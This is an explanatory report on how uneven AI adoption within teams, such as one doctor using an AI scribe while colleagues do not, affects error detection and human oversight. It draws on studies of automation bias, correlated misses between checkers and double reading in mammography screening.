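# Uneven AI adoption within teams and the quality of human oversight

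## What is uneven AI adoption, and what must human oversight do?

Uneven AI adoption means that people who work together differ in whether, how much or how they use AI tools. In this report, a team with uneven adoption is called mixed, and a team whose members all use AI to a similar degree, or not at all, is called uniform. The difference matters for safety because colleagues check one another's work, as when an editor reads a reporter's copy or a programmer approves a teammate's code. Human oversight of AI is, roughly, the part of that checking that should catch and correct an AI system's mistakes. Whether mixed teams check their work better or worse than uniform ones is an open question. Few researchers have varied adoption within a team and then counted the errors caught, so most of the evidence is indirect.

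Suppose a clinic has two doctors and a nurse. One doctor uses an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. The other types every note. The nurse gives injections, books tests and phones patients based on both doctors' notes. All three work in the same electronic health record (EHR), the shared digital patient record, which staff can often also use to order drugs and tests.

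Haimovich and Fazel (2026) warn in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* that an AI scribe can omit a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or fabricate something, because it interprets a conversation as well as transcribing it. They want the clinician to check medications, doses, allergies, negations, left versus right, and the assessment and plan before signing. This is verification, which means comparing an AI output with evidence other than the output itself, such as the doctor's memory of the visit or the patient's drug list. Rereading the draft to see whether it sounds right does not count. The nurse, who was not in the room, can verify much less than the doctor can.

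The long-standing worry about such arrangements is automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following the aid when it is wrong, as when the doctor signs a draft with the wrong dose. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose the clinic also has clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or recommendations about a patient. If no warning appears about two drugs that interact badly, a doctor who is used to being warned may prescribe both. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

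An alert override means dismissing a warning and proceeding, which may be a mistake or good judgement. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings after receiving many of them. A workaround is an unofficial way of getting work done that departs from a system's intended procedure, as when the nurse stops trusting the scribe's notes and rings the doctor before every injection. In software, the usual checkpoint is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that is reviewed before it joins the main version. In every field discussed here, the author is the person who submits a piece of work, and the reviewer is the colleague who checks it before it takes effect.

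### Five ways adoption can differ

"Adoption" covers at least five different things, and a team can be even on one of them and lopsided on another.

Access is the easiest to count. The best recent figures come from *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), which tracked 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five US academic health systems. Of these, 1,809 (21%) were adopters, meaning they had received access to an AI scribe, whether or not they used it. The share ranged from 7.1% at Mass General Brigham to 63.6% at Yale New Haven. The non-adopters practised in specialties where at least one colleague had the tool, so the two groups are largely people who might read each other's notes, although the study did not look at individual teams.

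People with access to AI differ in how often they use it. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) reports an internal survey of 260 staff at TV 2, a Nordic broadcaster. About 82% used AI at work, but only 38% used it daily. Daily use ranged from 16.7% to 55.6% across eight units, though several of those units had fewer than twenty respondents. Even in the product and technology unit, where 91% used AI, fewer than half used it daily, so two developers who sit next to each other could easily differ in whether they use it every day.

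Seniority seems to matter too, but not in one direction. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT records from more than 1,700 organisations, six months after each had bought OpenAI's enterprise product. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer. Where juniors write and seniors review, that would typically make the reviewer the lighter user. The hospitals look like the reverse: 24.7% of attending physicians had scribe access against 5.5% of residents, the doctors still in training. (The hospitals set their own eligibility rules, so this may reflect policy more than appetite.)

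People also differ in the share of their work they delegate. Studies define "heavy user" and "light user" by this share or by frequency of use, and each sets its own threshold. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, found that 166 of 329 clinicians in a network of 14 emergency departments used an AI scribe between May 2024 and June 2025. The median user made 16.2% of their notes with it, and nobody used it for every note. By early 2026, 202 of the network's 414 clinicians were active users, and 77.3% of them drafted more than 40% of their notes with the scribe. The proportion of clinicians using it had stayed near one half, but users now drafted a much larger share of their notes with it, which widened the gap between them and their colleagues.

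Use varied similarly in the five-institution study. Of its 1,809 adopters, 577 used the scribe for at least half of their notes, 780 used it for less than half, and 452 had no usage data. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* gives the share of frequent users as 32%, which seems to count those with no data as infrequent users. Without that group, the share is about 43%.

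Agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, widen the differences in use further. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users had used its agent Codex in the preceding four weeks, yet Codex produced 63.3% of all the output those customers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. A workplace where everyone uses agents can still have many teams that mix light and heavy users. Almost everyone inside OpenAI uses Codex, but on a June day the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work by using several agents at once.

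Most employees elsewhere use AI far less. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the workplace-software vendor ActivTrak covering 120,620 employees at 1,009 organisations. Of these employees, 27% used AI like a search engine, 14% used it for drafting and routine tasks, 2% built it into their daily workflow, and 57% did not use it. ActivTrak has a commercial interest, and its pooled figures don't show how use divides within any one firm. Firms also tend to confine AI to parts of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on US Census Bureau survey data from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 57% of AI-using firms had it in three or fewer business functions. Users and non-users will therefore often meet where one department hands work to another.

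General practice in Britain was at an earlier stage. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 GPs, of whom 141 used scribes, 396 intended to, and 466 had no plans to. The survey used a national convenience sample and does not describe any single practice. Locums, the doctors who fill in at other people's practices, made up 17% of non-users but only 5% of users. This is relevant to teams because locums work from the notes of the doctors they fill in for.

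Skill and openness are much harder to measure. Skill means knowing what a tool gets wrong and how to check it, which is different from using it a lot. One interviewee at TV 2 described having to call out teammates who relied uncritically on AI answers. Heavy users who check the answers and heavy users who don't would look identical in a usage log. Openness is whether colleagues know who used AI for what. Employers' records are a poor guide to it, since people can paste work into a personal account. The ChatGPT figures above, for instance, cover only the workspace the employer pays for.

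### The three jobs of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its processes, outputs or context of use create risk. In their account, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Dividing a team's oversight into three jobs is useful because a change in who uses AI may help with one and hurt another.

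Human oversight starts with detecting errors. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the relevant cues are available and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. In the clinic, the nurse who reads a fluent note with a missing allergy has no cue that something is wrong. The usual measure of detection is the miss rate, the share of real errors that one or more checkers fail to catch.

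Noticing a mistake achieves little if the overseer cannot correct it. Correction requires authority, competence, enough time and an intervention that is practical at that moment. For example, a nurse may suspect a wrong dose but be unable to amend the note, and the doctor may already be in the next consultation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* sets out four requirements for an effective overseer: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own conduct (which a badly fatigued person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Motivation could easily vary in a team with uneven AI adoption, where a reviewer may resent being handed a colleague's machine-written work.

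Finally, human oversight must make clear who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. In their hiring example, there was a risk that each of two formally designated overseers would leave the job to the other. *Don't blame me (2026)* draws on moral philosophy, in which responsibility typically requires both a causal link to the outcome and knowledge of what was happening. In its drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. The paper calls for responsibilities to be spelled out, partly so that overseers do not become scapegoats.

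Gaube and colleagues also insist that someone has to assign oversight and train people for it, because it does not arise incidentally. Much of the checking in a mixed team does not meet this requirement. For example, nobody told the clinic's nurse that reading the notes was now also a check on an AI system.

### Who reviews whom

The author and the reviewer may each be an AI user or a non-user, which makes four pairings. The table shows what the reviewer in each pairing probably has to work with. Its entries are inferences from how people and tools work, not measurements.

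| Author | Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | Typical faults of AI output, familiar from the reviewer's own use | Faults that the reviewer's own AI tool repeats or passes over |
| User | Non-user | The work itself, with no AI suggestion to lean on | Which parts came from AI, and how such tools tend to fail |
| Non-user | User | The work, plus an AI's second opinion on it | Errors the AI also misses; whether the AI's objection is itself mistaken |
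| Non-user | Non-user | Familiar signs of human haste or doubt | Slips that an AI check might have flagged |

Reviewers notice how a note is written as well as what it says. A terse, untidy note can signal a rushed consultation, and an experienced colleague will read it more carefully. AI drafting may remove that signal. One GP in the British survey complained that the scribe makes every consultation look the same, "which makes the review of notes less meaningful". This is a single comment, but the effect is plausible and would apply to both users and non-users of AI.

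The table also makes the pairing look more stable than it is. Every scribe user in the emergency network wrote some notes with AI and others without, so the same two colleagues could move from one row to another several times in a shift. Unless the author says whether they used AI, the reviewer may not know which row applies.

### Two rival expectations

Differing tools may preserve an independent check, since a reviewer who never saw the AI's suggestion cannot have deferred to it. If author and reviewer work differently, they should also be less prone to correlated errors, where both miss the same cases more often than they would by chance. On this view, the clinic benefits from the doctor's typing and would lose that benefit if it pushed everyone onto one tool.

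The other expectation is that colleagues who use different tools can no longer check each other's work. Reviewers need shared knowledge of how the work was produced, what usually goes wrong with it and how much of it one person can reasonably read. A non-user may lack the first two, and a heavy user can produce more than colleagues have time to examine. People may then approve work without checking it, avoid reviewing it, or assume that someone else has verified it. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for the polling firm Gallup that most frequent AI users see no change in collaboration, which is slight evidence against the strongest version of this expectation. But frequent users are not necessarily the people who review the output, and collaboration covers more than checking.

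Both expectations came true in one software team at TV 2. One developer had begun using AI throughout the work while another remained deeply sceptical, and the team's guidelines had not settled what was acceptable. After a problem in the live product that people linked to AI-generated code, the sceptic began to scrutinise the enthusiast's work more closely, as defenders of an independent check would hope. Other developers became reluctant to review code they suspected came from AI, though evidently they had to guess which code that was. Discussion polarised, and the enthusiast eventually withdrew from it. This account covers one team and comes largely from one interviewee. Moe and colleagues did not count how many faults the extra scrutiny caught or how many were missed while others held back.

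## Does a second checker help when both people rely on the same tool?

A second checker helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. If two people each miss 10% of errors, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they always miss the same errors, which is no better than having one checker. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Much of the case for keeping a non-user on the team rests on the idea that two AI users miss more of the same errors than a user and a non-user do.

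### The arithmetic of a second check

Call the two people's miss rates m₁ and m₂, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is zero if one person's miss tells you nothing about whether the other will miss the same error, and it rises as their misses coincide. The chance that both miss an error is then:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The term m₁m₂ is the share of errors that would get past two independent checkers, and the rest is the additional share that gets past both because they tend to miss the same errors. The formula is a rearranged definition of correlation, so it holds whatever makes the misses coincide, such as a shared tool, shared training or errors that are hard for anyone to see. It assumes that one person's objection is enough to stop the work.

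The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair | Miss rates | r | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI users | 10% and 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| AI user and non-user | 10% and 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| Two non-users | 20% and 20% | 0.1 | 5.6% |

The probability that both people miss an error is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055 for the two AI users and 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.032 for the mixed pair. The mixed pair does best even though the non-user misses twice as many errors as the AI user they replaced. When one AI user misses an error, a second AI user would also miss it 55% of the time, while the non-user would miss it only 32% of the time.

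The mixed pair would lose this advantage over the two AI users if the non-user missed about 40% of errors instead of 20%, or if the AI users' correlation were about 0.24 instead of 0.5. Few teams would know which correlation was closer to their own. The bottom row may also be too optimistic, since colleagues who work without AI often learned the job from the same people and could easily share blind spots. The formula ignores the false alarms that a second checker adds.

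### Two people watching the same aid

Psychologists studied this problem in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch a set of gauges and press a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and the map were always right.

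Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves. The aid also gave a wrong instruction six times, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, getting 88.67 of the 100 events right compared with 83.68 for the others, because the aid was correct about the remaining 88.

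This pattern should make two users of the aid tend to miss the same events. The aided students missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, and the unaided students missed about 3%. If their misses on those events were otherwise independent, two aided students would both miss about 17% of them, while one aided and one unaided student would both miss about 1%. This is an extrapolation from Skitka's averages, since she formed no such mixed pairs. It also favors the unaided student because it covers only events on which the aid failed. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the unaided students got an average of 71.85 right and the aided students 83.03.

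Skitka then tested actual pairs, but gave everyone the aid. The 144 students were split into 48 pairs and 48 solo operators. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and also worked through multiplication problems. Adding a second person did not reduce omission or commission errors. Across conditions, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. At that miss rate, two people watching independently would both have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

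Teaching people about the errors themselves did help. Students whose training described omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen had a reliable effect. No form of training reduced omission errors, perhaps because a missing warning, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check.

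The crew experiment is an imperfect test of a second checker because the co-pilot had other work to do and could act only through the pilot. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) also notes that the experiment did not measure how closely each person watched the system. The pairs may have failed because both people trusted the aid, or because each left the watching to the other.

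### Leaving it to the other person

Psychologists call the latter tendency social loafing, where people put less effort into a task in a group than they would alone. It is a different problem from correlated errors. The formula treats the two miss rates as fixed, but if people relax because they know somebody else is checking, both rates go up, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

Cymek and her co-authors tested whether a second checker helps in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Their 36 participants had to verify an automated system's decisions by opening the raw data behind them, while also doing two other jobs. Some believed they were solely responsible for the checking, and others believed they shared it with the person at the next workstation. On average, people working alone fully checked 112.3 of the 144 decisions, and people with a partner checked 84.6. Together, the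 two partners covered 125.0 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. Two people who each checked as much as the solo operators, and did so independently, would have covered about 137. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

In Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer automation failures than people who worked alone, and each pair's combined total was no better than a solo worker's. But this happened only when participants thought nobody would look at their individual results. When they expected personal feedback, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

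Most review at work happens in sequence, with one person finishing before the other starts, and the results for this arrangement are more encouraging. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search for rare target letters hidden in simulated mammograms. In one experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and inspectors working in pairs did not reduce their effort. Solo inspectors found about 40% of the targets and pairs found about 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent solo inspectors. False alarms roughly doubled, from a very low rate.

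In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague. The marks were correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the colleague had become tired. These second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone took 7.6 seconds, so the gap may be due as much to extra effort by the first inspectors as to loafing by the second. In the final quarter, the pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%. But Cymek scripted the colleague's marks, so the pairs' score combines results from people who never saw each other's actual work.

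Two differences may explain why a second person helped here but not in Skitka's cockpit. Cymek's inspectors had no automated aid that could lead them both to miss the same things, and they had only one job to do. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which people checked chemicals while doing other tasks, and the second checkers did much less checking once they could see a reliable colleague's ratings. A busy reviewer at work probably has more in common with those participants.

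The earlier checker can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards marked by a robot that had supposedly inspected them already. After a long run of correct marks, the robot missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched for about as long and covered about as much of each board, so the students with the robot seem to have paid less attention to what they were looking at.

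The mixed pair's low correlation in the invented example assumes that the non-user judges without knowing what the AI produced. But a non-user who reviews a colleague's AI-drafted note or code sees the AI's answer from the start. Even if they have never opened an AI tool, they may be in much the same position as the students who followed the robot. Reviewers' independence depends at least as much on what they see, and when, as on whether they use AI themselves.

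### Do people who share a tool make the same mistakes?

The example also assumed that AI users' misses would be strongly correlated. A large experiment on medical novices suggests that this can be wrong.

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to judge whether lung nodules on CT scans were benign or malignant. They randomly assigned trainees to have AI help during a training workshop, during the 30 test scans, during both or not at all. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. For every scan that a trainee got wrong, the researchers counted how many of the other 83 trainees in the same group also got it wrong. The average was 47.1 without AI, 41.3 with AI only in training, 25.7 with AI only during the test and 21.2 with AI in both.

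Some of that drop is automatic, because a group that makes fewer errors has fewer to share. Accuracy rose from 67.8% without AI to 75.5% with AI during the test. But if each group's errors had been spread randomly across the scans, the averages would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with it. The overlap beyond chance therefore shrank from about 20 people to about 5. Under the formula above, these averages imply a correlation of very roughly 0.36 among trainees without AI and 0.09 among those who used it during the test.

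That is close to the reverse of the invented example. On these figures, two trainees without AI would both get a scan wrong about 18% of the time, and two with AI about 8% of the time. For a mixed pair, the figure would also be about 8% if their errors were unrelated, and higher if they were positively correlated. Replacing one AI user with a non-user would therefore probably gain nothing in this setting.

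To allow for accuracy, He and colleagues formed committees of three from within each group, took a majority vote, and compared the result with what three people with independent errors would have achieved. The committees fell short by 5.1 percentage points without AI and by 2.3 points with AI during the test. The shortfall was largest, at 6.4 points, when people had AI only in training, perhaps because they had all learned from the same annotated examples. So the timing of AI use may matter, as well as whether people use it at all.

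The shared tool probably made the novices' errors less alike because it corrected many mistakes they already had in common. They had attended the same lecture and found the same scans deceptive. They also did not simply obey the AI, which matters because a shared tool makes errors coincide to the extent that people follow it when it fails. Trainees who had AI only during the test were wrong on 23% of the scans that the AI got right and 33% of those it got wrong, a fairly small gap. Behaviour was very different in Skitka's experiment, where students went wrong on about 6% of the events that the aid handled correctly and missed 41% of those it failed to flag.

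In a second experiment with 240 more trainees, one group had AI for only the first 15 of 30 scans. On the last 15, they were more accurate than trainees who had never had it, and their errors overlapped less with one another's.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The participants were beginners, the best of them won cash prizes, and the scan stayed fully visible beside the AI's estimate. Experienced staff might share fewer mistakes for the AI to remove. More worryingly, trainees who had AI only during the test found about 71% of the cancers, compared with 79% without AI. Their accuracy still rose because they raised fewer false alarms. The overlap figures combine missed cancers with false alarms, so they do not show whether AI users tended to miss the same cancers. He and colleagues also never combined AI users and non-users in one committee, although everyone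 had judged the same scans.

A trainee who weighs an AI estimate against a scan also works very differently from a heavy user who asks a language model to look for faults and passes on the answer. The heavy user's misses are mostly the model's misses. If two colleagues both work this way with the same model, their misses could be very highly correlated. If they use different models, the correlation depends on whether those models miss the same faults.

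Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that agreement is stronger between more accurate models and between models with shared characteristics. The overlap can be hard to predict. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between the two. An older comparison of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Today's models are far stronger, but if agreement rises with accuracy, models may make fewer errors as they improve while sharing a larger proportion of them.

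The r in the formula depends on how often two models are both wrong, which is not quite the same as how often they agree when both are wrong. That agreement causes a separate problem, because a reviewer whose model repeats the author's mistake receives what looks like confirmation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) captures both problems by taking all the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both are wrong in the same way. None of these studies involved people checking one another's work, but they suggest that giving the author and the reviewer different AI products would provide less independence than it appears to.

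### What the mammography studies compared

Breast screening provides much larger tests of double checking, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read each examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system was used to help determine how many radiologists would read each examination.

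The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes, and the reading workload fell by about 44%.

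The AI-supported process caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, so the miss rate was 19.5% instead of 26.2%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI-supported process caught more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Cancers found after a clear screening were somewhat less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI-supported process was no worse.

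This is strong evidence that a second human reader is not always the best use of a radiologist's time. It has little bearing on mixed teams, because every radiologist in one group had AI support and none in the other did. The trial also changed both the tool and the number of readers, so its headline result does not isolate the second reader's contribution on the high-scoring examinations. A colleague reading those without AI might have caught either more or less.

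Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested something closer to the pairing that the independence argument favours. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, its radiologists did not see the AI's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). An unaided person and a machine that judge separately can therefore do at least as well as two unaided people. This result doesn't show whether such a pair would beat two radiologists who both use the AI, which is the comparison a mixed team needs.

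Mixed pairs are common in German screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites who could choose for each examination whether to use an AI-supported viewer. Both readers used it for 107,769 women, only one did for 152,970, and neither did for 201,079. When only one reader used the viewer, the other did not see the AI's results, so these pairs had something close to the blinded second check in Cymek's experiment.

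When at least one radiologist in the pair used AI, the pair detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 when neither did, without calling more women back for further tests. The main analysis groups pairs with one AI user and pairs with two, so it doesn't show whether one did better than the other.

The German software can also both protect and weaken an independent check. Its "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious and the AI had rated it highly suspicious, so the radiologist had to look before learning what the AI had found. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in response to 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The AI's "normal" tag, however, was visible in the list before anyone opened the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this tag and 30 seconds on those the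 AI had left unclassified. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, so they had not stopped looking altogether. But if the tag is wrong, two AI users may both hurry past the same cancer, while a partner without the viewer has no such reason to hurry.

Comparing one-user pairs with two-user pairs would not settle the matter, because some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for examinations already tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this when they compared AI with no AI, but it would also complicate a comparison of one-user and two-user pairs, as would differences in how individual radiologists respond to AI. An experiment that decides in advance which team members get the tool avoids this self-selection.

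## What happens when only one member of a team has AI?

*Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) reports an experiment by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which pairs of students wrote best when only one partner had AI. This is the most direct evidence so far on mixed teams, but the experiment did not measure how well they check the AI's output.

The 120 students worked face to face in 60 pairs. Each pair first wrote a 700-character press release for an imaginary electric bicycle, without AI, and then another for augmented-reality glasses. For the second release, one randomly chosen partner could use the Chinese language model Kimi in 40 pairs, and both partners could use it in the other 20. Marketing professionals, who did not know which pairs had AI, graded the releases from 1 to 7 on writing, content and originality.

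| Who had AI | Quality (1–7) | Minutes taken | Difference between what partners said |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner | 5.65 | 10.0 | 0.631 |
| Both partners | 5.25 | 15.2 | 0.510 |
| Neither | 4.98 | 30.5 | 0.609 |

The quality gap between pairs with one AI user and pairs with two is fairly large (about 0.8 standard deviations). But with so few pairs, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

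For the last column, software turned everything each partner said into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the score is the distance between the two lists. The researchers call this score cognitive diversity and treat a high value as a sign that the partners brought different views to the task.

### Two explanations for the advantage

The researchers think pairs with one AI user produced better work in part because they disagreed more. In their account, an AI user brings generated material, a partner without AI brings their own knowledge, and the two argue about what to write, whereas two AI users start from similar output and settle too early. The researchers classified each sentence the students spoke and found that disagreement, tension and hostility made up about 2.8 percentage points more of the conversation in one-user pairs than in two-user pairs. In the first task, when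 nobody had AI, such remarks made up less than 3% of the total. Pairs with more of these remarks also had higher diversity scores, and pairs with higher diversity scores got better grades.

By the study's estimates, however, disagreement explains little of the 0.40-point gap in quality. Only about 0.06 points are explained by disagreement leading to more diverse views, and those views to higher quality. Another 0.28 points are explained by diversity without any increase in disagreement. But pairs with one AI user did not score significantly higher on diversity than pairs with none. Giving AI to one partner seems to have left the diversity of views about the same, while giving it to both reduced it.

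The difference in speed has a separate explanation. In one-user pairs, one partner asked far more of the questions, and pairs with more one-sided questioning finished sooner. This accounts for roughly 2.4 of the five minutes that one-user pairs saved compared with two-user pairs. The researchers think that the partner without AI asked and the partner with AI answered, which reduced discussion. But their measure divides the larger number of questions by the smaller, so it doesn't show which partner asked more. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of questions, which matters for oversight. A student who asks "Where did that figure come from?" is checking the work, while one who asks "What should we write next?" may be deferring to their partner.

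### What the experiment can support

Only the comparison between pairs with one AI user and pairs with two is randomised. Every pair first did the task without AI and for a different product, so the fall from 30 minutes to 10 reflects practice and the change of product as well as AI. The randomised comparison looks sound because the two groups had almost the same average grades (4.96 and 5.03) and times (30.6 and 30.4 minutes) in the task without AI.

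The explanations are less well supported because the researchers did not randomly assign some pairs to disagree more or ask more one-sided questions. Livelier or more able students might argue more and also write better, even if arguing did not improve their writing. The diversity score may also reflect the partners' roles. If one person reads out Kimi's suggestions and the other asks about them, their words will differ even if they agree on everything. However, pairs with more one-sided questioning did not have higher diversity scores, which counts against this concern.

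The larger problem for oversight is that the researchers planted no errors and did not measure how much the pairs checked Kimi's work. A pair that efficiently questioned every sentence and a pair that accepted Kimi's first draft could both finish in ten minutes. Their grades would differ only if the second pair's mistakes were bad enough for a marketing professional to mark them down.

The partners without AI also differed from many non-users at work. About 95% of the students had used generative AI before, so most probably knew how it tends to fail. They lacked it for one task because of a random draw, and they presumably knew who had it, since they sat beside their partner. A non-user at work may be a sceptic who has never used AI and doesn't know whether the document they are reviewing came from it.

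A larger experiment found no advantage in limiting teams to one AI access point. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) randomly assigned 122 teams of three to five people to have no AI, one ChatGPT access point or one per member. The teams wrote careers articles for students and a digital strategy for a retail chain. Their average quality scores out of ten were 5.59 without AI, 5.99 with one access point and 5.97 with one per member. Teams with several access points were more likely to do very well or very badly.

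The whole team shared the single access point, so this was not strictly a test of having one AI user. The results from teams in which everyone had access are perhaps more relevant. Those teams did better when one or a few members wrote most of the prompt text, although Li and colleagues did not control who did the prompting. How unevenly members split the number of exchanges with ChatGPT made no significant difference. Together with the Shanghai result, this suggests that a team can leave some members without AI and lose little or no quality in its written work, but it is much less clear that the quality would improve.

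### Choosing among ideas

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, comes closer to measuring judgement. It reports a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

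Pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better than those of people working alone without AI. Over the same baseline, the gain was 0.37 for individuals with AI and 0.39 for pairs with AI. An individual with AI therefore did about as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI did not do significantly better on average than pairs without it. However, about 15% of the solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% for people working alone without AI.

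Participants first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random. The ideas AI users chose were still better, because they had better ones to choose from. The researchers conclude that AI mainly helps to generate ideas and that human judgement remains valuable for choosing among them. They suggest that AI tends to agree where a colleague might object, and that people may find it harder to criticise ideas they have not fully worked out themselves.

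The experiment had no mixed pairs, so its results are not enough to conclude that a team should let one member generate ideas with AI and another choose among them without it. It also tested choosing the best of five ideas, which is a different task from finding a mistake in one. The researchers hid the other conditions from participants so that they would not compare themselves with others. That was sensible for their purposes, but people in mixed teams have to deal with such comparisons.

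*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports another large field experiment with the same limitation, at the clothing retailer Gap. All 388 participants had Microsoft's Copilot, and the experiment varied only how pairs used it. Pairs who had to use it together wrote worse documents than pairs who could work as they liked. But the joint sessions all took place in the afternoon, and many pairs could not connect with each other or ended up using Copilot separately.

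### Deference, suspicion and effort

A partner without AI could notice a mistake and still let it through. The Shanghai researchers draw on status characteristics theory, which holds that groups treat certain visible traits as signs of competence and give more influence to the people who have them. Access to AI might be such a trait, in which case the partner with AI would make the decisions and the other would ask for guidance and follow it. But the researchers did not measure status or deference. The extra disagreement in their one-user pairs is some evidence against simple deference, but it does not show who objected or whether the objection changed the text.

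Uneven access to AI may also affect how people see each other. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025), 484 people played games in pairs, where each player could cooperate with the other or exploit them. In some pairs, one player could consult an AI assistant and both players knew it. This did not significantly change how often people cooperated, but in one of the two games, players without AI rated people with AI as more competitive than the AI-assisted players did (0.69 against 0.56).

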